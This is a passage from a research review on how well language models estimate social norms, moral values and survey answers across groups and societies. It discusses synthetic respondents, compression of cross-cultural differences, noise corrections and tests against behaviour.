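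These are extreme cases. Across the American questions, the median increase in *η*² was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the model and the prompt. Part of the increase may also come from a lack of variation within groups. Suppose two equally large groups have average answers of 2.9 and 3.1, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Group membership then explains about 1 percent of the variance. If a model gets both averages right but its answers within each group have a standard deviation of only 0.1, group membership explains 50 percent, because the model has removed nearly all the disagreement within the groups.

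Either error can mislead someone who uses the results. Chen and colleagues imagined a team looking for the group with the strongest opinion on each question. The synthetic answers made the gaps between groups two to four times too large, and a team relying on them would have picked the wrong group in about half of the American cases.

Correlations between synthetic answers can be wrong too. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. The researchers had 37 models answer as these employees and combined six aspects of realism, including the correlations between answers and the differences between demographic groups, into a single score.

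The best model scored 0.81. A statistical method that learned the distributions and correlations from other employees' answers, without a language model, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. The synthetic answers usually had relationships in the right direction, but each person's answers varied too little across questions, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19 for real employees. A simple program could tell synthetic respondents from real ones almost perfectly.

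Relying on the synthetic answers would also have led to false conclusions. In an indirect effect, one attitude influences an outcome through another. The researchers tested seven indirect effects that were absent in the human data, and four were statistically significant in the models' answers.

Demographic differences were more realistic in this study. Changing an employee's role in the prompt moved the models' answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46. For education, the figures were 0.33 and 0.44. These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings because the two studies measured different things. A model can reproduce the size of the differences between groups but still overstate the importance of group membership if its answers vary too little within each group. Models' answers may also be more stereotyped on political attitudes than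 on attitudes to work.

Large samples of synthetic respondents don't solve these problems. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) compared language models' answers to questions from a national survey of media use with those of 8,693 real people in 2024 and a similar number in 2025. EXAONE, a model developed in Korea, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash each generated answers for about 8,000 fictional Koreans. Each fictional person had a detailed life story and demographic characteristics sampled to match official statistics.

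The models often identified which services were more popular. Across the yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone had used generative AI or a social network, correlations between the synthetic and real percentages ranged from 0.70 to 0.91, but the estimates were off by 14 to 19 percentage points on average. The errors also differed between groups. Gemini's errors followed a stereotype about age, while EXAONE's were consistent with a tendency to agree too often.

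Kim and Cho then used 30 percent of the real respondents to correct the synthetic answers. Within groups defined by sex and age, this reduced the average error from 18.3 to 4.9 points for Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 for EXAONE. But using those real respondents' answers alone gave an error of 3.6 points. The corrected panel did better only when the researchers had fewer than about 250 to 860 real responses, or when one of the models had to estimate groups with no real responses.

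The Lithuanian and Korean studies concern work and media use, so they are evidence about the method more than about norms. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) are more optimistic. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, they used a 2024 European survey of attitudes to AI and found that several models reproduced much of the ordering of age and education groups on broader questions, but did worse on questions about specific uses of AI at work.

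The researchers argue that the right test depends on how the synthetic answers will be used, and their results support this. Conventional statistical models predicted individuals best, but their predictions varied much less than real answers did. A demographic lookup has the same weakness because it predicts the same answer for everyone with the same characteristics. This makes it a poor substitute for a population, though it is a good baseline for individual predictions. An auditor of norms can usually avoid the need for synthetic respondents by asking the model directly for the distribution. If the auditor does need them, the validation should cover whichever property the claim relies on.

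### Accuracy for groups within a society

A model that estimates the national average well may still be wrong about the young, the poor or the religious. Testing this requires a larger survey than testing the average. If a group makes up a quarter of Strimling and colleagues' sample, it supplies only about ten ratings per scenario, and the standard error doubles to 0.64 points.

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with 100 American annotators on 400 rules of thumb about social and moral conduct. Models and annotators estimated what share of people would agree with each rule, choosing from five options that ranged from under 1 percent to over 90 percent. The researchers then measured how many steps each model's answer was from the most common answer in each demographic group.

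Nine of the eleven models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. Eight were closest to people earning between $75,000 and $100,000 a year, and the other three, including GPT-4o, to people earning under $30,000. The researchers concluded that models align best with younger and wealthier people, but the evidence on income is mixed.

The result is suggestive at best. With fifty annotators rating each rule, many groups would have supplied only a few answers, and the annotators agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. They also answered in 2019 and 2020, while the researchers ran the models in 2024. The result also shows which group is closest, but not how much closer it is than the others.

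Annotators were estimating how many people agree with a rule, so if a model's estimates match those of young people, they reflect young people's view of society, not necessarily their values. That view may even be the most accurate one. To find out, an auditor would have to ask people in each group whether they agree with the rule themselves, then have the model estimate the percentage who agree in each group.

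Giving a model a more detailed description of a person doesn't necessarily make its answers more accurate for groups. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two models up to eight characteristics of Americans who had taken the World Values Survey, including their religion, income and occupation. Overall, these descriptions didn't clearly bring the models' answers closer to people's, and often made them less accurate. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups. Both models were small and one dates from 2023, so stronger models may use the descriptions better.

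### Expected sanctions

Even an accurate appropriateness rating leaves out what happens to someone who breaks the norm. If a candidate laughs during an interview, the interviewer might ignore it, tell colleagues or object on the spot. These reactions are sanctions, and people's expectations about them help keep a norm in place.

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested whether models expect the same sanctions as people. They adapted 450 short descriptions of norm violations from an existing collection of everyday situations and gave three to each of 871 Americans. The participants chose what observers would do and should do, from options such as doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person and informing an authority. They answered separately for family and close friends, for acquaintances such as coworkers, and for strangers.

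People expected observers to do less when the observers didn't know the violator well. The share of answers predicting that the observer would do nothing rose from 22 percent for close relationships to 38 percent for acquaintances and 60 percent for strangers. The share predicting verbal or physical confrontation fell from 35 percent to 12.5 percent and then 8 percent.

All six models predicted sanctions too often, and they matched people's judgements least well when the observer was a stranger. The models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did predict inaction more often for strangers. The smaller open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66 percent. When asked what observers should do instead of what they would do, the models switched from predicting gossip to recommending confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

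The models also underestimated how often close friends and relatives would feel shame or guilt themselves. These feelings made up about 19 percent of the emotions people expected from them, but only 4 to 11 percent of those the models predicted. Someone ashamed of a brother's behaviour may quietly help to put things right, which a model that predicts only anger will not capture.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the behaviour about as wrong and inappropriate as people did, but still predicted too much punishment. Rai and colleagues suggest that outrage may be overrepresented in online text, or that post-training may reward clear condemnation. They didn't test either explanation, and they used only one wording of the prompt.

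The human answers are also predictions, and people often overestimate how harshly others will react. If the participants did so here, the models were further from people's actual behavior than the comparison suggests.

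## Comparing estimated differences between societies with survey data

Suppose people in three societies rate how appropriate it is to talk and to shout at a job interview, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate), and a language model estimates their average ratings. These numbers are invented:

| | Society A | Society B | Society C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, survey | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
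| Talking, model | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Shouting, survey | −1.2 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Shouting, model | −1.7 | −1.6 | −1.5 |

Across all six pairs of numbers, the model's estimates correlate with the survey averages at 0.97, even though the model puts the three societies in the wrong order for both behaviours. The correlation is high only because people in all three societies prefer talking to shouting, and the estimates reflect that. A model that gave every society the same estimates, 1.6 for talking and −1.6 for shouting, would have an even higher correlation of 0.98.

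To test the differences between societies, the auditor has to calculate the cross-cultural correlation for one behaviour at a time. Here it is −1 for both. The size of the differences needs its own measure:

compression ratio = standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies / standard deviation of the survey averages across societies.

For talking, the compression ratio is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so the model reproduces a quarter of the real spread. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If it had estimated 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5 for talking, the cross-cultural correlation would be perfect, but the compression ratio would still be 0.25.

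### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues applied these measures to the 90 societies and 150 scenarios of the Global Study of Everyday Norms. A typical society's average for one scenario comes from 54 ratings. The researchers asked GPT-5 what average rating people in a given society would give a scenario, such as arguing at a party, and averaged five answers.

The results suggested that models underestimate the differences between societies and do better on behaviour that people find vulgar. The researchers preregistered both hypotheses, recording their predictions and tests before collecting new data. They then repeated the study with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both predictions held for all three.

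| Model | Within-society correlation | Cross-cultural correlation | Same, corrected for noise | Compression ratio | Same, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The models were good at estimating which behaviours people within a society find more acceptable. But when the same scenario was compared across societies, their estimates only loosely matched the survey, and the differences they estimated between societies were less than half as large as the surveyed ones.

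The models exaggerated the differences between behaviours within a society, spreading their ratings of the 150 scenarios 1.33 to 1.58 times as widely as people did. Their underestimates of the differences between societies therefore can't be explained simply by a general tendency to give moderate ratings.

The compression remained when the researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour is in a named society, and when they used a scale from 0 to 100. The compression ratio was between 0.39 and 0.55 for every model and prompt.

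### Allowing for noise

Some of the mismatch comes from the survey, because an average of 54 ratings isn't exact. To measure this, the researchers split each society's respondents into two halves and correlated the halves' averages across societies. If that correlation is *h*, then

reliability of the full averages = 2*h* / (1 + *h*),

and the square root of the reliability is the noise ceiling. This is the correlation that a model would reach if its estimates equalled every society's true average. For example, if *h* is 0.68, the reliability is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.90.

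The ceiling in this study was 0.90 on average, so sampling noise can't explain why the correlations were only about 0.3. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised them to between 0.26 and 0.40.

Survey noise also makes societies look more different than they are, which makes a model's compression look worse. Noise in the model's answers makes the compression look milder, and an auditor who asks each question only once or twice may mistake that noise for cultural variation. On a subset of 26 societies and 120 scenarios, GPT-5.4's compression ratio was 0.53 when the researchers averaged five answers and about 0.64 when they averaged two.

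Models' advantage over individuals in the United States doesn't extend to every society either. Eriksson and colleagues calculated the share of respondents whose own ratings were further from their society's averages than a model's estimates were. Averaged over the 90 societies, this share was 82 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 58 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55 percent for GPT-5 and 46 percent for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, it ranged from 2 to 92 percent across societies.

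Part of the reason is that all four models rated everyday behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. This lowers their accuracy without affecting the correlations. (These figures don't rank the models fairly, because they ran with different reasoning settings.)

### Where the estimates are better

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the average cross-cultural correlation was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing. It was 0.28 for laughing out loud, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for all four models.

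The survey asked some respondents whether a person who disapproves of a behaviour would mainly see it as vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking sense. The more often respondents chose "vulgar", the better the models distinguished between societies, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differ on each scenario. The share who chose "inconsiderate" made little difference.

This pattern depends heavily on three behaviours. Respondents who named one of these problems called kissing, flirting and cursing vulgar about half the time, but no other behaviour more than about a fifth of the time. The pattern held when the researchers removed any one behaviour, but they didn't remove all three at once. An auditor has more reason to trust a model's comparison of societies on kissing in public than on vulgar behaviour in general.

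The models' errors were also smaller in more developed societies. With each society's overall level removed, the average error correlated with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income, at between −0.52 and −0.77. This correlation can arise even if models have no better information about rich countries. The norms of developed societies tend to be closer to the average of all societies, so a model that makes every society look average will be more accurate there. Ratings in developed societies also vary more between scenarios, which reduces the error of models that exaggerate this variation. Controlling for both differences removed most of the link with development, and for two of the models the link was no longer detectable.

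A further analysis supports this explanation. For every point by which a society's rating differed from the average of all societies, the models' estimates moved in the right direction by 0.26 to 0.44 points for Asian societies, but by only 0.18 to 0.29 points for Western ones. The models' estimates were more accurate for Western societies overall, but they were no better at capturing how those societies differ from the average.

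### Asking in the local language

People took the survey in their own languages, while the main prompts were in English. A model might give better estimates for Turkey when prompted in Turkish, because Turkish prompts resemble the text in which people discuss Turkish norms. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with 30 scenarios in 16 societies. Local-language prompts raised the cross-cultural correlation by 0.04 to 0.12 and moved the compression ratio 22 to 69 percent of the way to one.

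Claude Opus 4.6's compression ratio improved from 0.41 to 0.82, but its cross-cultural correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. The model's ratings varied more between societies without matching the surveyed differences much better.

The researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages to separate the effect of language from that of society. Using each country's own language again roughly doubled the spread of Claude's estimates compared with English, but the estimates did not follow the surveyed differences any more closely. Estimates from GPT-5.4 and Gemini followed them slightly better, but the improvements were small enough to be chance. Using a different language for each country can produce differences simply because the model uses the rating scale differently in each language.

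Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia is a cleaner test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries when prompted in either English or Arabic. An auditor should therefore use local-language prompts as a check and report the results in both languages, but shouldn't treat a larger spread between societies as evidence of accuracy.

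### Change over time

GPT-5's estimates of change over twenty years correlated weakly with the change between two surveys, and only because of the scenarios about headphones. The same was true of Claude Opus 4.6, whose correlation of 0.23 fell to zero without those scenarios. GPT-5.4's correlation was zero even with them included.

Norms became more permissive in 56 percent of the scenarios, so always guessing "more permissive" would be right 56 percent of the time. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro beat this baseline, getting the direction right in 65 percent of scenarios. GPT-5 was right in 52 percent, Claude in 50 percent and GPT-5.4 in 46 percent. Those three results are poor, even though a perfect model might not have matched the measured changes exactly, since some of the change may come from differences in who took part in each survey.

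### How good is the survey?

All these comparisons use samples that don't represent whole countries. Collaborators recruited people through email, social media and survey companies, and the average respondent was in their late twenties. According to *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed the attention checks, and the pass rate varied widely between societies.

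Unrepresentative samples are a bigger problem for comparing societies than for describing one society. If students took the survey for course credit in one country and a survey company paid adults to take it in another, a difference between the groups could look like a difference between cultures. Both halves of a country's sample come from the same pool of recruits, so the noise ceiling doesn't reveal this problem, and the real ceiling could be lower than 0.90.

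Eriksson and colleagues compared their respondents' values with those in nationally representative surveys, and the correlations across societies were 0.73 for freedom of choice, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. The averages for students alone were almost identical to those for all respondents. These checks suggest that the survey captures real cultural differences, though values such as belief in God may be easier to measure than a preference about talking on a bus. Weaknesses in the survey may therefore partly explain the low correlations for ordinary behaviour. Large nationally representative samples rating everyday behaviour would show whether this is so.

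Better samples already exist for some regions, but on other subjects. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel and provides weights to make each national sample representative. The survey measures values and opinions, so it is a better benchmark for those than for everyday norms.

### Moral values in 48 countries

A separate research group found large errors in models' estimates of moral values in 48 countries when it compared them with survey answers from 90,802 people (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*). The full study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*.

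*Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which participants rated statements about care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity from 1 to 5. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, repeating every question ten times. They ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google.

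To measure the total error for a country, they used the Euclidean distance:

distance = √ Σ (model's estimate − survey average)²,

where the sum runs over the six values. If a model is off by 0.3 points on each value, the distance is √(6 × 0.09), or 0.73. The distances were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were too high for care and authority in Western countries, and too low for equality and purity in most countries.

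This could be another form of compression. Suppose people in Nigeria rate the statements higher than people in Canada do. A model that places both countries near the middle will underestimate Nigeria's ratings and overestimate Canada's, even without any specific prejudice about either. So the direction of the errors alone doesn't show that the models learned a stereotype of Nigerians as less moral. Differences in how people use rating scales may also contribute. If people in one country give high ratings to almost any statement, a model that doesn't account for this habit will seem to underestimate their morality.

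The researchers collected new data from 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the same local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations, so language didn't explain the errors. A second questionnaire, based on a theory that treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate, gave the same pattern across 63 countries.

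The study has a larger sample than the Global Study and corrects for age and sex, but its main data still came from people who took the survey online. The OpenAI models are also old (GPT-4o dates from May 2024), so the size of these errors is weak evidence about current models. The study by Eriksson and colleagues used newer models and still found weak cross-cultural accuracy.

### Why another study found a correlation of 0.90

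These findings seem to contradict *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025), which reports a correlation of about 0.90 between models and the World Values Survey across 19 topics and 55 countries. The researchers prompted each model to recall the norms about a topic in a country, reason about whether the behaviour is acceptable there, and give a score from −1 to 1. They averaged five answers and correlated the scores with the survey averages.

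Only the best of the 20 models, Claude 3 Opus, reached 0.90, and the average was 0.77. But the main reason for the contrast is that the researchers pooled all 1,045 combinations of country and topic into one correlation, as in the example with talking and shouting. The topics range from terrorism and wife beating to divorce. Much of a high correlation can come from rating terrorism lower than divorce in every country.

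How far it can get depends on how much of the variation comes from the topics. If a model gives every country the correct worldwide average for each topic, then

pooled correlation = √(variance between topics / total variance).

If topics accounted for 81 percent of the variance, a baseline that predicted the same topic average for every country would score 0.90. The paper doesn't report this baseline, so we don't know how much of its 0.90 reflects differences between countries.

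The results for everyday norms give a rough idea of how much the choice of statistic matters. A within-society correlation, like a pooled one, mainly tests whether a model orders behaviours correctly. GPT-5's within-society correlation was 0.86 and its cross-cultural correlation was 0.27, a difference of 0.59 for the same model and data. The gap between GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation and EvalMORAAL's 0.90 is 0.63. Across the four models, the change of statistic would account for 89 to 95 percent of each model's gap. This is approximate because the two studies used different questions, countries and models, but it shows that their results don't have to conflict.

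The cross-cultural correlations of EvalMORAAL's models may be higher than about 0.3, though. Countries differ greatly over subjects such as homosexuality and divorce, and people write about those differences a lot, so the models may well distinguish between countries better on these topics than on reading a newspaper in a restaurant. Mohammadi and colleagues could check this by calculating a separate correlation for each topic from the data they already have.

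Newer models' scores correlate more strongly with survey data than GPT-3's did. Ramezani and Xu's 2023 study, which Mohammadi and colleagues use for comparison, found correlations of only 0.35 to 0.41 between GPT-3's scores and the World Values Survey. However, the pooled correlation can't show how much of the improvement comes from knowledge of topics and how much from knowledge of countries.

Averaged across models, the correlation with survey averages was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones. The gap is large enough that an auditor shouldn't apply the overall figure to South Asia, for example. But a correlation also depends on how much the survey averages vary. If people in a country condemn nearly everything on the list, the averages are close together, and errors of the same size will lower the correlation more. Reporting each region's average error alongside its correlation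 would help distinguish this effect from worse estimates.

The researchers also counted every missing answer as 0, the middle of the scale. If the average among people who answered is −0.8 and a tenth of respondents didn't answer, the country's score becomes −0.72. Countries where more people decline to answer sensitive questions will therefore look more tolerant than the answers indicate.

### When the question doesn't name a country

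Many people ask a model for moral advice without saying where they live. In a 2024 study, Tao and colleagues placed the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a chart of values in 107 countries and territories. The answers leaned towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map* reproduces the chart.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also finds a Western default. When models answered as a "typical person", their answers fell among those of Catholic European countries on a similar chart. Naming a country moved the models' answers only part of the way towards that country's, which again resembles compression.

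For everyday norms, the default resembled the models' own estimates for the United States, but not because those estimates were typical of the 90 societies. Eriksson and colleagues ranked the societies by how close a model's estimates for each were to its estimates for the others, and the United States came between 40th and 81st.

A user who writes in Arabic might expect an answer that fits an Arabic-speaking country, even without naming one. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether GPT-4o mini gives such answers. They asked it 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart about whether actions such as tax evasion, divorce and political violence can be justified. They used each country's survey languages but never named the country.

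The model's answers varied by language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The researchers then compared how far apart countries were in the model's answers and in the survey data. Differences between WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and other countries were often smaller in the model's answers. Differences within each group were mostly the same or slightly larger.

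The effect wasn't the same for every topic:

- On bribery, tax evasion and similar offences, the model was stricter than people almost everywhere, and its answers hardly varied.
- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around the levels typical of WEIRD countries.
- On political violence, people in nearly all countries were strongly opposed, but the model's answers varied more than theirs and were often near the middle of the scale.

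Given the last result, an auditor can't assume that models always understate differences between societies. The paper's account of the second group of topics is also inconsistent. It describes the model as more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries, but people in WEIRD countries are more accepting of these behaviours, and the model's answers cluster around theirs. The model was therefore probably more permissive than people elsewhere.

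These results come from the model's own answers, so they don't show what it would have estimated if the researchers had named a population. The method also can't distinguish between countries that share a language. Argentina and Mexico receive the same scores because the Spanish questions don't specify a country.

### Do models reflect the country that made them?

If language models default to Western values because American companies build them, Chinese models should be closer to Chinese opinion. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of Chinese and American respondents, using 36 statements about moral values and 19 questions from the World Values Survey.

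The researchers first rescaled each person's and each model's answers to have the same average and spread, so a general habit of giving high or low ratings couldn't affect the result. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of answers, which after rescaling equals the correlation across questions.

All 20 models answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, the average similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher. The gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Prompting in the language of the people being compared raised similarity by about 0.04 on average. Telling the model that it shared their nationality had a similar effect, and neither change came close to removing the gap.

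The differences came mainly from a few subjects. The models and American respondents rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and beating children and claiming benefits illegitimately as less justifiable. On the statements about moral values, the gap came mostly from care, which the models and Americans rated much higher.

On those statements, even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so the measure could also make a model look American. But Haslett and colleagues found that the tilt towards Americans was much stronger in all 20 models than in the Chinese average. Another limitation is that five models, including GPT-4o, always declined some of the World Values Survey questions when given no nationality, so the researchers left them out of that comparison.

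The study shows that having a Chinese developer isn't enough to give a model typical Chinese values. It doesn't show how accurately the models would estimate Chinese opinion, because it asked them for their own views or told them to answer as someone of a given nationality.

### Disagreement within countries

A model can come to agree more closely with a survey while its answers become less diverse. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) had six small open models answer World Values Survey questions as people from 14 countries. It measured diversity as the average difference between the answers of respondents from different countries, on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2.

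The researchers then trained the models on survey answers. Agreement with real respondents rose in every model, but diversity fell below 11. In one version of Google's Gemma 2, agreement rose by about two points while diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so nearly all the synthetic respondents gave the same answers. The human score includes differences between individuals as well as between cultures, so it doesn't measure cultural variation alone. Because agreement can rise while diversity falls, an auditor should report both.

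Models can also match a country's majority without reflecting how divided people are. Borah and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a personal preference conflicts with a local norm, such as a guest in Japan who wants to keep their shoes on when the host expects visitors to take them off. People from five countries chose what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate.

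Participants agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country, probably because people share a simple picture of a foreign culture but know from experience that opinions at home vary. If so, outsiders asked to judge whether a model describes Japan correctly may rate it as accurate because it repeats their stereotype. People in Japan should provide the comparison data, even though their answers will vary more.

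The models often chose the same option as the majority, but the correlation between their uncertainty and people's was at most 0.24. They also treated norms as more negotiable in Western and Latin American settings and as stricter in much of Asia and the Middle East. Borah and colleagues warn against treating this pattern as a fact about those countries. A model can underestimate the measured differences between societies and still exaggerate how uniformly people in some of them follow norms.

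## Comparing inferred norms with what people do

Surveys record what people say, so even if a language model and a survey agree that Americans find laughing at a job interview rather inappropriate, we don't know whether candidates do it. Respondents may give whichever answer sounds respectable, misremember their own behaviour, or disapprove of something they do themselves. Psychologists call this last mismatch the value-action gap. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) cites a long line of research on it, especially on environmental behaviour.

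A model trained on text may have the same problem more severely, because people rarely write about ordinary behaviour. The model may learn what people say about a behaviour better than how often they do it.

Researchers have compared inferred norms with behavior much less often than with survey answers. They have compared models with people in everyday choices, economic games and field experiments, but have rarely checked whether a norm inferred from a model predicts what people do.

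### Consistency and prediction

Tests that compare a model's output with what people do (prediction tests) are easy to confuse with tests that compare the model's stated values with its own choices (consistency tests).

A model can pass the consistency test and fail the prediction test, or the reverse. If a model rates honesty as important and returns every lost wallet in a role-play, it is consistent, but its behavior is a poor prediction of what people do if only half of them return wallets. Another model might act against the norms it endorses, yet estimate the share of returned wallets correctly. Auditing social norms requires the prediction test, while a company that wants to know how its assistant will behave needs the consistency test.

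### Designing a prediction test

The auditor starts with a behaviour that the norm should affect. A norm can exist even if people often break it, so the auditor learns little from only counting the candidates who laugh at interviews. Comparing two settings is more informative. If people disapprove more of laughing at interviews than at parties, they should laugh less at an interview than at a party when something equally funny happens.

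The model must not have seen the results. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) shows how to ensure this. Vivalt gave models the detailed plans that economists often register before they run a study, and asked them to forecast the effects without web access. The comparison included only studies whose findings first became public after the model's reported knowledge cutoff. The models could also flag any result they remembered, and they flagged none in the studies that Vivalt kept.

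The auditor also needs a baseline that doesn't involve a language model, such as the average of earlier results or a forecast that nothing will change. For yes-or-no behaviour, a common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(predicted probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the person did it and 0 if not. The improvement over the baseline is then

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / baseline's Brier score).

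A skill of zero means that the model adds nothing.

Finally, as in comparisons between societies, the auditor should test differences separately from averages, because small effects barely change the Brier score. In one of the vaccination trials described below, an effect of five percentage points changed the score by only about 0.002.

### Everyday choices

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave the same 30 tasks to 100 Americans and to six models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, most of them released in 2024. Each model did every task 100 times. The researchers chose tasks they expected to bring out one of seven values: environmentalism, privacy, financial priorities, diversity, heterogeneity, multiculturalism, or community and religion. The prompts didn't mention these values.

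On 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 came closest, with no significant difference on four tasks each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed on all 30. These are some of the results:

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy fruit at a farmers' market for $50, not at a chain store for $45 | 76% | Claude 100%, the others at most 5% |
| Add a tip to a restaurant bill (average) | 19.1% | 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini) |
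| Choose the most eco-friendly of four flights, at a higher price | 28% | 0% to about 50% |
| Pay $15 to a shop that doesn't sell customers' data, not $12.50 to one that does | 70% | 100% for all six |
| Keep a quotation from the Quran when editing an email | 46% | 0% (Gemini) to almost 100% (four models) |

A statistically significant difference can be small. Gemini's average tip was almost the same as people's, but the tips were distributed differently. On the privacy task, every model made the same choice as most people, and the mismatch arose because 30 percent of people chose differently. The mismatch on the fruit basket task is more serious, because five models almost never did what three quarters of people did.

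The coding of values is also uncertain. The researchers classed the fruit basket as a financial priority, but someone who pays five dollars more may want to support local farmers or may expect better fruit. The choices alone also don't establish a norm, since a person can prefer the farmers' market without thinking that others ought to shop there.

Tipping is the clearest social norm in the table, because Americans share an expectation of about 20 percent. Specifying the United States in the prompt raised the models' tips slightly, but they stayed well below 20 percent. Specifying Japan lowered them slightly, although many people in Japan consider any tip rude. The tips therefore differed less between the two countries than the actual norms do, a pattern similar to that in the estimates of norms across societies.

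Rewording the prompt mostly made little difference. Reordering the options made a large difference for every model, but no order the researchers tried made the choices resemble people's.

This is still a weak test of behaviour. The participants didn't actually pay bills or buy flights, and Arunasalam and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have guessed the ethical point of a task and chosen accordingly. The researchers also had the models make their own choices instead of estimating what Americans would tip, and such estimates might have been more accurate.

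### Models' stated values and their choices

Shen and colleagues tested whether the values that seven models stated were consistent with the actions they chose. They asked each model whether it agreed with each of 56 values in every combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work and religion. In a separate task, the models chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The researchers used eight versions of every prompt and averaged the answers.

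The chosen action contradicted the stated value in 14 to 19 percent of the 7,392 cases. The researchers describe the gap as substantial, but a baseline makes it look smaller. Between 70 and 80 percent of the answers were agreement. If a model agreed 80 percent of the time in both tasks, and its answers in one were unrelated to its answers in the other, they would conflict in

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent

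of cases, and at 70 percent agreement this rises to 42 percent. The models were therefore much more consistent than chance. GPT-3.5 is a possible exception. In 1,385 of its 1,421 contradictions, it rejected the value and then chose the action that expressed it, so it may simply have favoured such actions whatever the value.

Some contradictions may come from the test items, which the researchers generated with a language model. For example, a model agreed with loyalty in the context of American religion but selected the action of criticising members of one's religious group when disagreeing with them, which many loyal people do. Annotators from the relevant cultures judged 88 percent of sampled actions correct, so errors in the items could account for much of a 14 percent gap.

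Several models were less consistent for African and Asian countries than for North America and Europe. We can't tell whether this resembles the value-action gap among people in those countries, because the study didn't measure people's values or actions. The models also chose between two written actions, which is closer to answering a survey than to acting.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring conduct by comparing models' stated values with the dialogue they write in 4,941 scenarios. It found a mismatch between the two that persisted even when the models reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the mismatch more reliably than intervening in the reasoning did. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a model's principled reasoning as evidence of what it will do. Even if a model's dialogue matched its stated values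 perfectly, that would not show that the model describes people correctly.

### Giving, cooperating and punishing

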